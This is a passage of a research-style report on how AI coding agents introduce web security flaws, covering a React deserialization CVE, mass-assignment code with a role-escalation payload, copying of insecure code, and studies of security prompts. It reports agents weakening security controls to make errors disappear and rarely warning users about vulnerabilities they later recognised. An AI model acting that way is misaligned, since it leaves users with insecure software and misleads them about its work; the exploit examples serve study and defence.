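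That low count doesn't show that agents handle deserialization safely, because most of the audited applications used JavaScript or TypeScript, where data is usually serialized as JSON rather than with pickle or as Java objects. An audit of Python, Java or PHP applications could give a very different result. Deserialization flaws also deserve more attention than their frequency suggests because they can be so severe. Morkonda and colleagues list a typical severity score of 9.8 out of 10 for them, compared with 8.8 for SQL injection and 6.1 for cross-site scripting.

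### The December 2025 React flaw

An application can have a deserialization flaw even if its own code never deserializes anything unsafely. On December 3, 2025, React (2025) announced such a flaw in Server Components, a feature that runs part of a React application on the server. An attacker could take over the server with a single malicious request, without logging in. The flaw, CVE-2025-55182, received the maximum severity score of 10.

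React lets a browser call functions on the server by converting the browser's request into a function call. CERT-EU's *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) attributes a flaw in the code that decoded these requests to unsafe deserialization. An application that supported Server Components could be vulnerable even if its developer had not written any functions for the browser to call.

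The danger depended on which version of the relevant React packages was installed, so neither an agent nor a human reviewer could have ruled it out by reading the application's own code. Four releases were vulnerable, the earliest 19.0 and the latest 19.2.0. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in React Server Components and Next.js* reports that the flaw also affected versions 15 and 16 of Next.js, a popular framework built on React.

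On December 11, React (2025) disclosed further flaws in the same packages, which could crash an application or expose its source code. They affected the versions that had fixed the first problem, so developers who had upgraded promptly had to upgrade again. Hosting companies also added firewall rules to block the original attack, but Vercel, which makes Next.js, warned customers in its *Summary of CVE-2025-55182* not to rely on them.

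This matters for coding agents because they often choose which packages to install. An agent that asks the package manager for the latest release will get a repaired version, but one that writes a version number from memory may choose a vulnerable one, particularly if its training data ends before December 2025. Starting from an old template can cause the same problem. *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in React Server Components (CVE-2025-55182)*, an advisory from Bangladesh's government incident response team (BGD e-GOV CIRT), recommended treating applications built from templates as potentially vulnerable.

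An application's dependencies can also turn out to be vulnerable after the agent has finished. Deng and colleagues list updating vulnerable dependencies among the jobs that agents leave to users. Somebody who built a site by describing it to an agent may not know that it uses React, let alone that React needs an urgent update.

The flaw affected only applications with server-side React code, according to the React team. Many vibe-coded applications combine React with Vite, a tool for building web front ends, and this setup usually runs React only in the browser. None of the studies described here measured how often agents install vulnerable versions, so the number of React applications that agents have built isn't a good estimate of how many were exposed.

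### Object mapping

The billing application might have a profile page where Alice can change her name and phone number. An agent could write the update like this:

```python
@app.patch("/profile")
@login_required
def update_profile():
    for field, value in request.json.items():
        setattr(current_user, field, value)
    db.session.commit()
    return jsonify(ok=True)
```

This code requires a login and changes only Alice's own record. It works with any field on the form, so it will pass a test that changes her name. But Alice can send this instead:

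```json
{"name": "Alice", "role": "admin"}
```

The loop copies both fields into her record, and Alice becomes an administrator. MITRE's list of weaknesses includes this kind of mass assignment as CWE-915. The repair is to name the fields that she may change:

```python
    for field in ("name", "phone"):
        if field in request.json:
            setattr(current_user, field, request.json[field])
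```

The application now ignores `role` and any sensitive field added later. With the original loop, adding a `credit_limit` column to the user table would let customers set their own credit limits, even though nobody had changed the profile code.

Several frameworks encourage or require such a list. Ruby on Rails makes developers name the permitted fields, and Laravel, a PHP framework, blocks fields that aren't on a model's list. Both also let developers permit every field. If a new phone number field isn't saving, an agent should add it to the list, but it could also turn the protection off, and the user would see the same result.

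When an application lets the browser write directly to a Supabase database, row-level rules control which rows a user may change, but not which columns. A rule that lets users update their own profiles can therefore also let them change their roles, if those are stored in the same row. To prevent this, the developer can restrict which columns users may update or keep roles in a separate table.

The same problem can occur when data leaves the application. If a handler turns an entire database row into JSON, the response may include a password hash or an internal note that the page never displays. Alice can read it in her browser's network traffic. The solution is again an explicit list of fields, this time for the response.

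A list of permitted fields doesn't check their values. SecurityWeek reports that four of the five agents in Tenzai's test built applications that accepted orders for a negative number of items, and three built applications that allowed products with a negative price. The prompts didn't include a requirement that these numbers be positive. Customers have to be able to choose a quantity, so a list of permitted fields would not have prevented the negative quantities.

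#### Is mass assignment rare or just uncounted?

Mass assignment is essentially a permission problem, since a user may edit their own record but not their role. OWASP nevertheless classifies it under data integrity. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A08:2025* lists 14 types of weakness in that category, including CWE-915 (mass assignment) and CWE-502 (deserialization). *BountyBench* (2025), which tests how well AI agents attack and repair real software, also places its one CWE-915 flaw under data integrity.

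This could make mass assignment seem much rarer than it is. The audit of live applications found only 12 data-integrity flaws, or 1% of the total. If the auditors followed OWASP's list strictly, those 12 include every case of mass assignment they found. But an auditor who finds that a customer can become an administrator might reasonably record it as broken access control. The audit's published totals don't show which category the auditors used.

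If one in ten of the audit's 339 access-control flaws were mass assignment, that would be about 34 cases, almost three times as many as in the whole data-integrity category. If none were, then either mass assignment is rare in these applications or the audit missed most of it.

None of the agent studies described here reports a separate rate for mass assignment. SusVibes has no tasks labeled CWE-915, the entry for mass assignment, although it includes the broader CWE-913, which covers several ways of misusing a program's objects and code. A basic exploit test would be easy to write. It would log in as an ordinary user, submit a profile update with an extra `role` field, and check whether the role had changed.

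## What happens to security as an agent makes one change after another?

A coding agent rarely builds an application in a single task. Each task starts from the code that earlier tasks produced, so a flaw introduced in one can remain and affect later ones. Experiments differ on how often security gets worse over a series of changes, but none shows it reliably getting better.

Besides making new mistakes, agents working on existing code can add flaws by copying unsafe code from elsewhere in the project, applying a protection to only part of the application, or weakening a security control to make something work.

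### Copying from nearby code

Suppose the billing application's invoice route doesn't check ownership, so any logged-in user can view any invoice. A developer asks an agent to add credit notes, and the agent uses the invoice route as a template and omits the same check. The application now has two flawed routes, and the next agent that looks for an example may find either one.

In an experiment at ETH Zurich, Sun and colleagues measured how much nearby code affects what agents write. In each of 96 tasks, an agent had to write a new back end in a project that already contained up to five other applications. The back end didn't depend on these neighbours, and the prompt didn't mention them or security. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each neighbour, and also ran every task without neighbours. The task and the tests stayed the same, so a consistent difference in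 the results must come from the neighbours.

Compared with no neighbours, insecure neighbours lowered the secure-and-correct rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure neighbours raised it by an average of 4.4. The drop ranged from 2.1 points for Claude Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3, and the gain ranged from 1.4 points for GLM 5.3 to 9.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Each agent made 288 attempts in each condition, so a change of three or four points for a single agent could be chance. The overall pattern is more convincing, because all three agents did worse beside insecure code and better beside secure code, with an average gap of 7.8 points between the two. When the prompt told agents to follow the existing style, five neighbouring examples had a larger effect than one, whether they were secure or insecure.

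The agents mostly reproduced the type of flaw they found nearby. In a further test where each neighbour had only one type of flaw, the largest increases were for badly protected credentials, path traversal and cross-site scripting. Neighbours with unrelated flaws had only small and inconsistent effects, so agents don't seem to become generally careless after reading bad code.

SQL injection and incorrect authorization were also among the seven types of flaw tested, but they did not increase the most, so the experiment is weaker evidence that agents copy missing ownership checks. However, the neighbours were separate applications with their own rules. Agents may copy more when the old and new routes belong to the same application and handle similar data.

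The effect was much larger in a second experiment, on C and C++ projects. There, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 91% to 42%.

This larger figure does not apply to web applications. The C and C++ tasks tested for memory errors, which languages such as Python and JavaScript largely prevent. The researchers also chose tasks where the project already contained very similar code. The agents had to read the surrounding project to complete these tasks, whereas in the back-end experiment they could ignore the neighbouring back ends. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents copy more when they rely more on existing code. If so, the back-end experiment may underestimate copying in everyday web development, where a new route usually resembles the old ones and shares their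 helper functions.

When the researchers asked agents to explain their vulnerable C and C++ code, the agents said in 76.5% of their answers that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. This explanation fits the experimental results, though models don't always explain their own choices accurately.

### Protections that cover only part of an application

An agent can also add a good protection but fail to apply it everywhere it is needed. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* attributes 110 of the 1,186 flaws in its audit of live applications to this mistake. Two-thirds of these were critical or high severity.

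In one application, the agent created a new group of routes and a middleware function that refuses requests without a key. Simplified and with the names changed, the code looks like this:

```js
app.use('/new', requireKey, newRoutes)

app.post('/frames', extractFrames)
app.post('/transcript', transcribeAudio)
```

The first line checks for a key on every request whose address starts with `/new`. The other two lines define older routes whose addresses start differently, so it doesn't check requests to them. The application had 11 older handlers like these, and anyone could call them without a key.

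A developer could easily miss this. If they call a new route without a key, the server refuses the request, so the protection seems to work. Any existing tests of the older routes also pass, because those routes behave as before. Requiring a key on the older routes would have broken every test and program that called them without one. Leaving those routes open is therefore easier for an agent that works until the tests pass.

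The developer can close the gap by applying the check to the whole application and listing any routes that should be public. In Express, a JavaScript framework, middleware normally protects only the routes defined after it, so an agent that adds `app.use(requireKey)` at the bottom of the file leaves all the routes above it open.

The opposite mistake is to protect the older routes but leave the check off a new one, as happened with the WebSocket connections in DryRun's test. Adding a route that gets around an existing check is a security regression, which is a change that removes, weakens or bypasses a protection that worked before. The 11 older handlers were not a regression because they never had a key check.

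Some operations need several independent checks, and an agent may improve one and overlook another. *SecProbe* (2026), a study of how coding agents deal with vulnerabilities, describes a task in which an agent had to serve stored files only to registered callers. The agent blocked requests for files outside the permitted folder, but guests could still read the files inside it. In another case, the agent limited the types of object a program would rebuild from received data, but the program still accepted values that the policy prohibited.

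One working check can also hide the failure of another. A third *SecProbe* task required each change to an application's settings to include the current version number and a fresh nonce, a value that the server should accept only once. The agent left the faulty nonce check in place. A tester who sends the same request twice will see the server reject the second one, because the first has already changed the version number. The flaw appears only when the second request has the new version number and the old nonce. These cases show how such flaws escape notice, but not how common the flaws are.

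### Fixes that weaken a control

When a security control causes an error, relaxing it is often the quickest way to make the feature work. Deng and colleagues attribute 100 flaws to such fixes, most often in access control, and rate 77 of them critical or high in severity. One example is the login route with a fixed username and password, which an agent added to get around a login error.

Another trigger they mention is an error in cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), the system that determines which other websites may read a server's responses. Suppose the billing company moves its pages to a new web address but leaves the server at the old one. The browser will stop the pages from reading invoices until the server lists the new address as trusted. An agent can add that one address, or it can make the server trust every site that sends a request. The page works equally well after either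 change. But if the browser attaches Alice's cookie to requests from other sites, trusting every site lets any site she visits read her invoices.

Agents often repeat flaws caused by fixes. Deng and colleagues had an agent running GPT-5.6 Terra redo some of the original tasks with a short prompt, and these flaws returned in 13 of 27 runs, the highest rate for any of the seven causes they tested. Flaws caused by incomplete protection returned in only 4 of 30 runs.

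These runs cover only nine and ten flaws respectively, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is plausible. This is because an error message gives the agent an immediate problem, and weakening the control is one of the few quick solutions. Whether the agent accounts for the older routes may depend more on which files it happens to open.

Human developers also introduce vulnerabilities when they fix bugs. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026), a study of AI repairs to code that configures servers and networks, cites earlier research on 78 vulnerabilities that bug fixes had introduced at Mozilla.

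Incomplete protections and weakened controls together account for 210 flaws, or 18% of the audit's total. More than half came from unstated requirements, which an agent can miss in its first version of the code. The audit did not count copying as a separate cause, so some of the flaws attributed to unstated requirements may also have been copies of earlier mistakes.

### Ten rounds of revision

The auditors had to work out the cause of each flaw afterwards. Other researchers have given models a series of requests and checked the code as it changed.

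In an early study, *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had GPT-4o revise ten secure pieces of C and Java code ten times each, with no human review in between. Critical vulnerabilities increased by 37.6% after five rounds. In one case, GPT-4o was asked to improve performance and immediately removed a check that kept data within its allotted memory. The model is now old, and many of the flaws were memory errors in C, so the size of the increase is weak evidence about current agents and web applications.

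*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment. It used 24 single-file programs in Python and Java, each with its own tests and security checks. The programs covered six kinds of work and averaged 124 lines. Three models revised every program in runs of ten revisions. The requests in each run were for new features, better performance, stronger security or general improvement. This produced 288 chains of revisions.

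The static analyzer Semgrep counted critical and high-severity findings before and after each chain. The table gives the degradation rate, the share of chains that ended with more findings than they started with.

| Component | GPT-5 Nano | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database operations | 21.2% | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| Input handling | 6.2% | 3.1% | 14.3% |
| Authentication | 5.0% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
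| Resource management | 17.9% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Cryptography | 6.2% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| File paths | 8.8% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| All components | 10.5% | 6.2% | 4.2% |

Database code had the highest degradation rate for two of the three models, but it isn't necessarily the component most at risk. Semgrep searches for known patterns, such as a query that includes a user's text directly. If a model deletes a permission check, the remaining code may contain nothing for Semgrep to flag. The low rates for authentication may therefore reflect the scanner's limits as much as the models' behavior.

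A degradation rate also leaves out the chains that improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left more findings in 18.8% of its database chains, but the average number of findings across all its database chains fell by 0.31, and DeepSeek-V3's average fell by 0.88. The models must have removed findings from some programs while adding them to others. Some of the findings that disappeared may have been false alarms, because the researchers chose programs that already had their defences in place.

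The percentages are also less exact than they look, because the number of chains behind each one is unclear. According to the study's design, each model had 16 chains per component, so the lowest rate above zero should be 6.25%, which is higher than the reported 2.2%.

In a separate set of chains with GPT-4o, Chen and colleagues compared different kinds of requests, this time counting findings of every severity. Requests for new features had the highest degradation rate, at 52.8%, followed by vague requests to improve the code (44.5%) and requests to improve performance (38.2%). Even requests to strengthen security had a rate of 28.6%. These figures are much higher than those in the table, but they include minor findings and come from an older model. The amount of code changed had little correlation with whether security got worse.

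A model can also remove a protection without producing any new scanner findings. Chen and colleagues give three examples:

- After a request to simplify the code, a model deleted a function called `validate_user_input`. The database queries were still parameterized, so the change removed a second layer of protection without creating an obvious injection flaw.
- After a request for better performance, a model replaced specific error handling with code that ignored errors silently.
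- After a request for an administrator shortcut, a model added a route through the code that skipped the permission checks.

The administrator shortcut is the most serious of these, because it lets people do things the application previously prevented. All three requests were ordinary, and none was to make the program less secure.

To look for such changes, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 review the code from a series of unprotected GPT-5 Nano chains. It flagged 12.5% of them as ending with more weaknesses of this kind, while Semgrep reported degradation in 11.5% of the same chains. The two methods look for different problems, so either one alone could miss many of the chains that got worse.

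Each program in the experiment was a single file, so the results can't show how a protection spreads through a real application. A model revising one file can't overlook older routes in other files or copy neighbouring code from them.

### Building an application through pull requests

DryRun's test, which the company reported on March 11, 2026 (TechIntelPro, 2026), is closer to normal development. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini each used a series of pull requests to build a website for tracking children's allergies and a racing game with accounts and high scores. The requests contained no security advice.

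DryRun scanned all 30 pull requests and found at least one flaw in 26. The pull requests came from six separate builds, so each build had only about five in a row. The table, based on figures from Help Net Security, compares the number of flaws before and after each build.

| Application | Before | Claude Code | Gemini | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy website | 9 | 13 | 11 | 8 |
| Racing game | 0 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

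Five of the six builds ended with more flaws than they started with. The exception was Codex's build of the website, which ended with one fewer. A larger application has more places where a flaw can occur, so the total can rise even if each change is as safe as the one before. These figures therefore don't show that the agents' work became less secure over time.

DryRun also reported 143 issues across 38 scans. One scan for each of the 30 pull requests, two at the start and six at the end would make 38, so the 143 probably counts a flaw again if it was still there in the final scan.

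Claude Code's first two pull requests for the game each added a flaw that was still there when the game was finished. The first added a route that let people delete or damage data without logging in. The second let anyone see other users' records by changing an identifier.

The third request for the game, which asked for player accounts and saved games, produced the most flaws with all three agents. Most of the serious flaws in the finished games came from design choices the agents made during that task. An unsafe choice about logins or saved data can affect every later feature that uses them, so it is harder to correct than a mistake in a single route.

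The test did not compare the agents with human developers, and DryRun counted the flaws with a review tool that it sells. Two applications are also too few to rank the agents. The sequence of events is more useful than the exact counts, because it shows agents adding features while serious flaws from the first few requests remained.

### Longer sequences without security tests

Several benchmarks follow models through longer series of changes but test only whether the software works. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) began with 542 small Python functions. They gave each of six models eight successive requests per function and reran the original tests after each request. Although they told the models in the later requests to preserve what they had already built, between 40% and 73% of the functions, depending on the model,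 lost behaviour that had previously been correct.

Some of the largest losses followed requests to reject invalid input, which is often a security measure. In a real project, a developer who sees this kind of failure may ask the agent to fix it, and the agent could do so by removing the new check. Ma and colleagues did not test such repairs. Some of the models they used were also fairly old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B.

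More recent agents also struggle with long sequences. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) tested 12 models on tasks that build on one another, and scores fell to 38%, from more than 80% on isolated tasks. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), weaker agents tended to miss early requirements, while the strongest more often failed to make corrections or preserve what already worked.

These results can't be converted into a rate of security failures. If an agent breaks the invoice download, a customer or a test will probably notice, but if it breaks the ownership check, the download still works for everyone, including people who shouldn't have access. Security could deteriorate faster than function because nobody notices these failures, or more slowly because most changes never touch a permission check.

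Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, measured changes in the structure of the code. In each of 36 problems, an agent repeatedly extended its own program, starting with a fresh conversation each time. One measure, called structural erosion, captures how far a program's complexity collects in a few complicated functions. The researchers give each function a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

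Erosion, the share of a program's total weight in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10, rose in 77% of the agents' sequences. Cyclomatic complexity is roughly the number of different paths through a function. The share of redundant or duplicated code rose in 75.5% of sequences. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps.

Code that people maintain also erodes, but less often. Erosion rose in 53% of the 473 human-maintained repositories that Orlanski and colleagues used for comparison. The two groups aren't closely matched, because the agents wrote small programs from scratch and many of the repositories were large, established projects.

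*SlopCodeBench* did not test security, so it doesn't show that eroded code is more vulnerable. Duplicated code could plausibly leave more gaps in protection, because a developer who adds a check has to add it to every copy. Shukla and colleagues found that, in their revision chains, more complex code had more vulnerabilities. But both increased from one round to the next, so this doesn't establish that one caused the other.

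### How flaws could accumulate over months

No study found so far follows a whole web application through months of work by agents. The ETH Zurich experiment covers one step, the revision chains use single files, and DryRun's sequences contain about five pull requests each. The benchmarks with longer sequences don't test for vulnerabilities.

A simple calculation can show what the long-term result would depend on. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that each change to the billing application adds an average of 0.1 flaws, or one in every ten changes. Suppose also that each change leads to the repair of 2% of the flaws that already exist. The expected number of flaws after a change is then:

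new total = old total + 0.1 − (0.02 × old total)

The total stops rising when repairs balance new flaws, which happens at 0.1 ÷ 0.02 = 5 flaws. An application that starts with none has 2.5 flaws after about 34 changes and 4.3 after 100. One that starts with 10 flaws gradually falls to about 5.

Suppose the company adds a gate, an automatic check that blocks unsafe changes, and it stops 60% of new flaws. Each change then adds 0.04 flaws on average, and the total settles at 0.04 ÷ 0.02 = 2. Doubling the repair rate to 4% without a gate would lower the total to 2.5.

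The calculation assumes that:

- the rate of new flaws stays the same, however large or insecure the application becomes;
- every flaw has the same chance of repair, although a missing check may be much harder to find than an unsafe query;
- repairs don't create new flaws;
- the gate doesn't slow repairs down or change how the agent writes code.

It also counts all flaws equally, even though one open route to every customer's invoices can matter more than five minor mistakes.

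Copying breaks the first assumption, because each existing flaw makes further ones more likely. Suppose each flaw causes an extra 0.01 flaws per change. This cancels half of the repair rate, so the total settles at 0.1 ÷ (0.02 − 0.01) = 10 instead of 5. If each flaw causes 0.02 or more per change, agents copy flaws at least as fast as anyone repairs them, and the total keeps growing.

A gate helps more when agents copy flaws, because it also blocks some of the copies. At the lower rate of copying, a gate that stops 60% of all new flaws reduces the settled total from 10 to 2.5. Repairing old flaws has a similar extra benefit, because it removes examples that an agent might copy. Secure examples would also help, and a project that starts with enough of them could have a lower rate of new flaws from the beginning.

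Nobody has measured how often this kind of copying happens. The ETH Zurich experiment shows how a group of insecure neighbours affects one new application, but not how many more flaws a single mistake causes over hundreds of changes.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined whether problems introduced by AI tools persist in real projects. They identified about 302,600 commits by these tools in more than 6,000 GitHub repositories and compared scanner results before and after each one. Of the introduced problems they could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version.

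Most of the problems had disappeared, but developers may not have repaired most of the security flaws. Poor coding style and similar maintenance problems made up 89.3% of the findings. A problem also counted as gone if someone deleted or rewrote the code for an unrelated reason. Liu and colleagues used Semgrep to look for security problems, so the data probably includes few missing ownership checks.

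Researchers could replace the illustrative numbers with real ones by running the same exploit tests after every change in a long project and recording when each flaw appeared and disappeared. They would also need to test every route, including those the agent had not touched, because a change can leave an old route open or bypass its checks without editing the route's code.

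## How much do security instructions and stronger models help?

Security instructions can prevent many of the flaws coding agents would otherwise introduce, and they take only a few minutes to write. They work best for protections that almost every web application needs, such as secure cookies and hashed passwords. Researchers have measured much smaller gains in large existing projects, where the right check often depends on the project's own code. Stronger models also help, but not consistently.

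### One paragraph of security requirements

Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, measured the effect of adding one paragraph of security instructions to a prompt. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each built 100 web applications, ranging from one-page tools to platforms with several user roles. Each agent built every application twice, for a total of 400, once from the specification alone and once with the added paragraph. The paragraph asked for protections including parameterized queries, strong password hashing, secure cookies, security headers, protection against forged requests, and checks that users can act only on their own data.

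Andročec then ran the same scanners on all the applications. The average number of findings per application fell from about 20 without the paragraph to between 13 and 14 with it. Adjusted for complexity and programming language, the reduction was 35%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The reduction was similar for both agents. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

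These are scanner findings, and nobody checked whether an attacker could exploit them. Most of the improvement was in configuration problems, such as missing headers and weak cookie settings. An application needs roughly the same number of these settings whatever its size. This may be why the reduction was around 40% for the simpler applications and 26% to 30% for the more complex ones, although that difference could be due to chance.

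The results contain little evidence about broken access control. The paragraph asked for ownership checks, but scanners rarely detect missing ones. In an earlier and much smaller study, *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code build six applications twice, with and without a similar list of requirements, then tested them by hand for problems such as missing ownership checks and altered prices. Confirmed findings fell from 51 to 24 with the requirements, and all 13 critical or high-severity findings were in the applications built without them. Six pairs are too few for a reliable estimate, and one person made all the judgments, but the study suggests that instructions can improve more than headers and cookies.

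In the larger experiment, the agents met the new requirements partly by installing more packages. The average application went from about three direct dependencies to more than six, and high-severity advisories for vulnerable dependencies rose from 198 to 344. Advisories per dependency did not rise, so the increase came from the number of packages the agents chose rather than their quality.

Some of these packages served no purpose. Andročec looked at Node.js applications whose specifications mentioned no users, accounts or sessions. Agents added a login or session package to 17 of 38 such applications without the security paragraph, and to 36 with it. The agents seem to have treated requirements such as "hash passwords" as features to build, even when the application had no passwords.

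The advisories that came only from newly added packages traced back to `bcrypt`, `sqlite3` and `connect-sqlite3`. The vulnerable code was in tools that compile these packages during installation, so visitors to the running site may be unable to exploit it. The 67 applications that used at least one of the three packages averaged 5.1 high-severity advisories each, while the 12 that used only alternatives that don't need those tools, such as `bcryptjs` and `better-sqlite3`, had none. Andročec made this comparison after seeing the results, and 11 of the 12 applications came from Claude Code, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the difference. Naming a suitable library in the instructions is still an easy precaution.

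### Repeating the tasks that produced live flaws

Deng and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, looking for specific vulnerabilities instead of counting scanner findings. They selected 70 flaws from their audit of live applications and restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared. They then asked an agent to build the same feature and checked the code by hand for the flaw. They tested each flaw three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs.

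The baseline used GPT-5.6 Terra, a medium-strength model, and a short request like one a non-expert might write. Every other condition changed one thing from this baseline.

| Condition | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7% |
| Request says the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has a security skill (a reusable set of instructions) | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
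| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |

Asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate, although the request didn't name any protection. But in the test of login systems, where the basic prompt also asked for a "production-ready" application, none of the five resulting programs locked an account after repeated failed logins.

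The detailed technical request had the opposite effect. Deng and colleagues concluded from the records of the runs that agents followed the details more literally and used less of their own judgment about security. Suppose a developer at the billing company asks for "a route that takes an invoice number, loads that row from the database and returns it as a PDF". An agent can do all of this without checking who owns the invoice. A request whose details included the ownership rule might well have made the code safer. A request that spells out the implementation should therefore include the security requirements too, since an agent may treat those details as complete.

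Asking the agent to review its changes made little difference, and the small improvement could easily be due to chance. One reason may be that agents don't always fix the problems they notice. In some runs, they acknowledged a risk but left the flaw in. Asking about bugs separately, after the work is finished, may be more useful. When Sun and colleagues asked three agents whether the vulnerable C and C++ code they had just written contained any bugs, the agents identified the vulnerability about 70% of the time. The agents had rarely warned about it in their final messages, and two of them never had.

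The effect of an instruction also depended on how the flaw had arisen. Flaws from unstated requirements returned in 24.2% of baseline runs but only 6.1% of runs with the production-ready request. When the original agent had protected only part of an application, the rate fell from 13.3% to 3.3% with either that request or the security skill. Fixes that weakened a security control returned more often, in 48.1% of baseline runs and 25.9% of runs with either instruction. The skill made no difference to flaws from unfinished work, such as a login route with a note to add the password check later.

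Some of these groups are small, with as few as 21 runs per condition for unfinished work. The overall rates don't apply to ordinary tasks, because each task had already led an agent to write a vulnerability. Deng and colleagues scored only whether the original flaw came back, so the results don't show whether the agent introduced a different flaw or whether the feature worked.

For 22% of the combinations of flaw and condition, the flaw appeared in some of the three identical attempts but not in others. A developer who adds a security instruction and gets safe code on a single try has therefore learned very little about whether the instruction works.

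### Does a stronger model solve the problem?

Moving from the weakest GPT-5.6 model to the middle one cut the rate of returning flaws by about a third, from 39.5% to 25.7%. The strongest model brought no further improvement. It did somewhat better than the middle one on flaws caused by rushing to make something work, and somewhat worse on partial protections and on requests that were themselves insecure, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The two models did equally well on unstated requirements.

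The same thing happened with Google's models in the original SusVibes study. With the SWE-agent harness, Gemini 3 Pro produced working code in 37.1% of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 18.3%. But when Zhao and colleagues compared the models on tasks that all of them had solved, across three harnesses, 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Newer models have clearly improved over a longer period, and the best scores on Endor Labs' leaderboard rose during 2026. Waiting for better models therefore helps, but a developer who pays for the strongest model available today can't assume it will write safer code than the next strongest.

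A stronger model also doesn't reliably ignore insecure examples in existing code. In Sun and colleagues' web experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol was the agent most affected by the security of neighbouring code, with a 12.5-percentage-point gap between secure and insecure neighbours. In C and C++ projects, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also wrote much less secure code when similar code in the project was insecure.

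Instructions and model strength may work better together than separately. Deng and colleagues changed only one thing at a time, so they never gave the production-ready request to the strongest model. A vague instruction might help more when given to a model with more security knowledge, because the model has to infer which protections the instruction implies.

### Instructions about existing code

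Many teams tell agents to follow the existing project's conventions, which is sensible for naming and file layout but can also lead agents to copy vulnerabilities. Sun and colleagues repeated their copying experiment with prompts that told the agents to look at the existing services and match their structure and style. With this instruction, insecure neighbours lowered GLM 5.3's secure-and-correct rate by 9.0 percentage points, compared with 4.5 without it. The drop also grew for the other two agents. The instruction increased the benefit of secure neighbours too, so whether it helps depends on the code the agent finds.

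Sun and colleagues also tried warning the agents to be careful with existing code and not to copy its bugs. With this warning, Claude Opus 5 did as well beside insecure neighbours as with no neighbours. GLM 5.3 improved partly, and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than with no instruction. Secure neighbours also helped less with the warning than with the instruction to follow their style. The warning seems to have made the agents rely less on existing code in general, without making them better at telling good examples from bad ones.

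A general reminder to "follow best practices for security and avoid common vulnerabilities" helped more. It substantially improved all three agents' code when they built a back end with no neighbours. When the prompt also told agents to follow the existing style, the reminder reduced the damage from insecure neighbours but didn't eliminate it. Secure neighbours then brought little or no further improvement, perhaps because the reminder had already led the agents to add the same protections.

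The C and C++ tasks had a similar result on a larger scale. The reminder raised the share of attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code from 91% to 100% when similar code in the project was secure, and from 42% to 68% when it was insecure. That still left a large gap between the two cases.

### Weaker results in established projects

Zhao and colleagues also tested much more specific help in their SusVibes experiments. With a general security reminder, Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent reached a secure-and-correct rate of 11.8%. The rate rose to 14.5% when they had it list the types of weakness it might introduce before starting each task, and to 15.1% when they instead told it the exact type to avoid. On 186 tasks, these are gains of only five and six tasks.

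Both kinds of help also reduced the share of working solutions, from 57.0% to 50.0% when the agent listed the risks itself and to 55.4% when the researchers named the risk. Even when told the type of weakness in advance, the agent left the flaw in almost three-quarters of its working solutions. A current agent might make better use of the same hint.

One explanation is that the name of a weakness doesn't tell an agent what to check in a particular piece of code. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short Python tasks. It ran Codex, Claude Code and the open-source Qwen Code, all with the same open model, Qwen3.6, and gave them increasingly specific guidance. The table shows how often the agents wrote code that worked but contained the vulnerability the task tests for.

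| Guidance in the prompt | Attempts with the vulnerability |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| The general security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 OWASP secure coding principles | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant OWASP principles | 23.3% |
| Relevant principle rewritten for this kind of code | 16.7% |
| Instructions for the exact task | 6.9% |

Only the last two kinds of guidance, the rewritten principles and the instructions for the exact task, give measurably different results from no guidance. For example, one task asks for a function that stores users' data in a cache, and an attacker could fill up the memory. The relevant OWASP principles include checking the length of data. The rewritten principle is to limit both the number and the size of entries whenever code puts callers' data in a shared store. The instructions for the exact task also include what the function should return when the cache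 is full. These instructions work very well, but only somebody who already knows about the vulnerability can write them.

This test used the same reminder sentence as Sun and colleagues, but it had almost no effect here. A vague instruction may work only if the model knows how to fill in the details, and Qwen3.6 is much smaller than the models they tested. The tasks also differed, so this comparison can't show whether that explains the result.

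Guo and colleagues' system, PRECEPT, automates the rewriting. It runs an agent on practice tasks, works out why the agent failed, and revises a library of security principles that the agent reads before each task. It keeps a revision only if it helps in new runs without breaking too much working code. On short tasks that the system had not practised on, 97% to 98.5% of the agents' working code was secure, compared with 80% to 82% without guidance.

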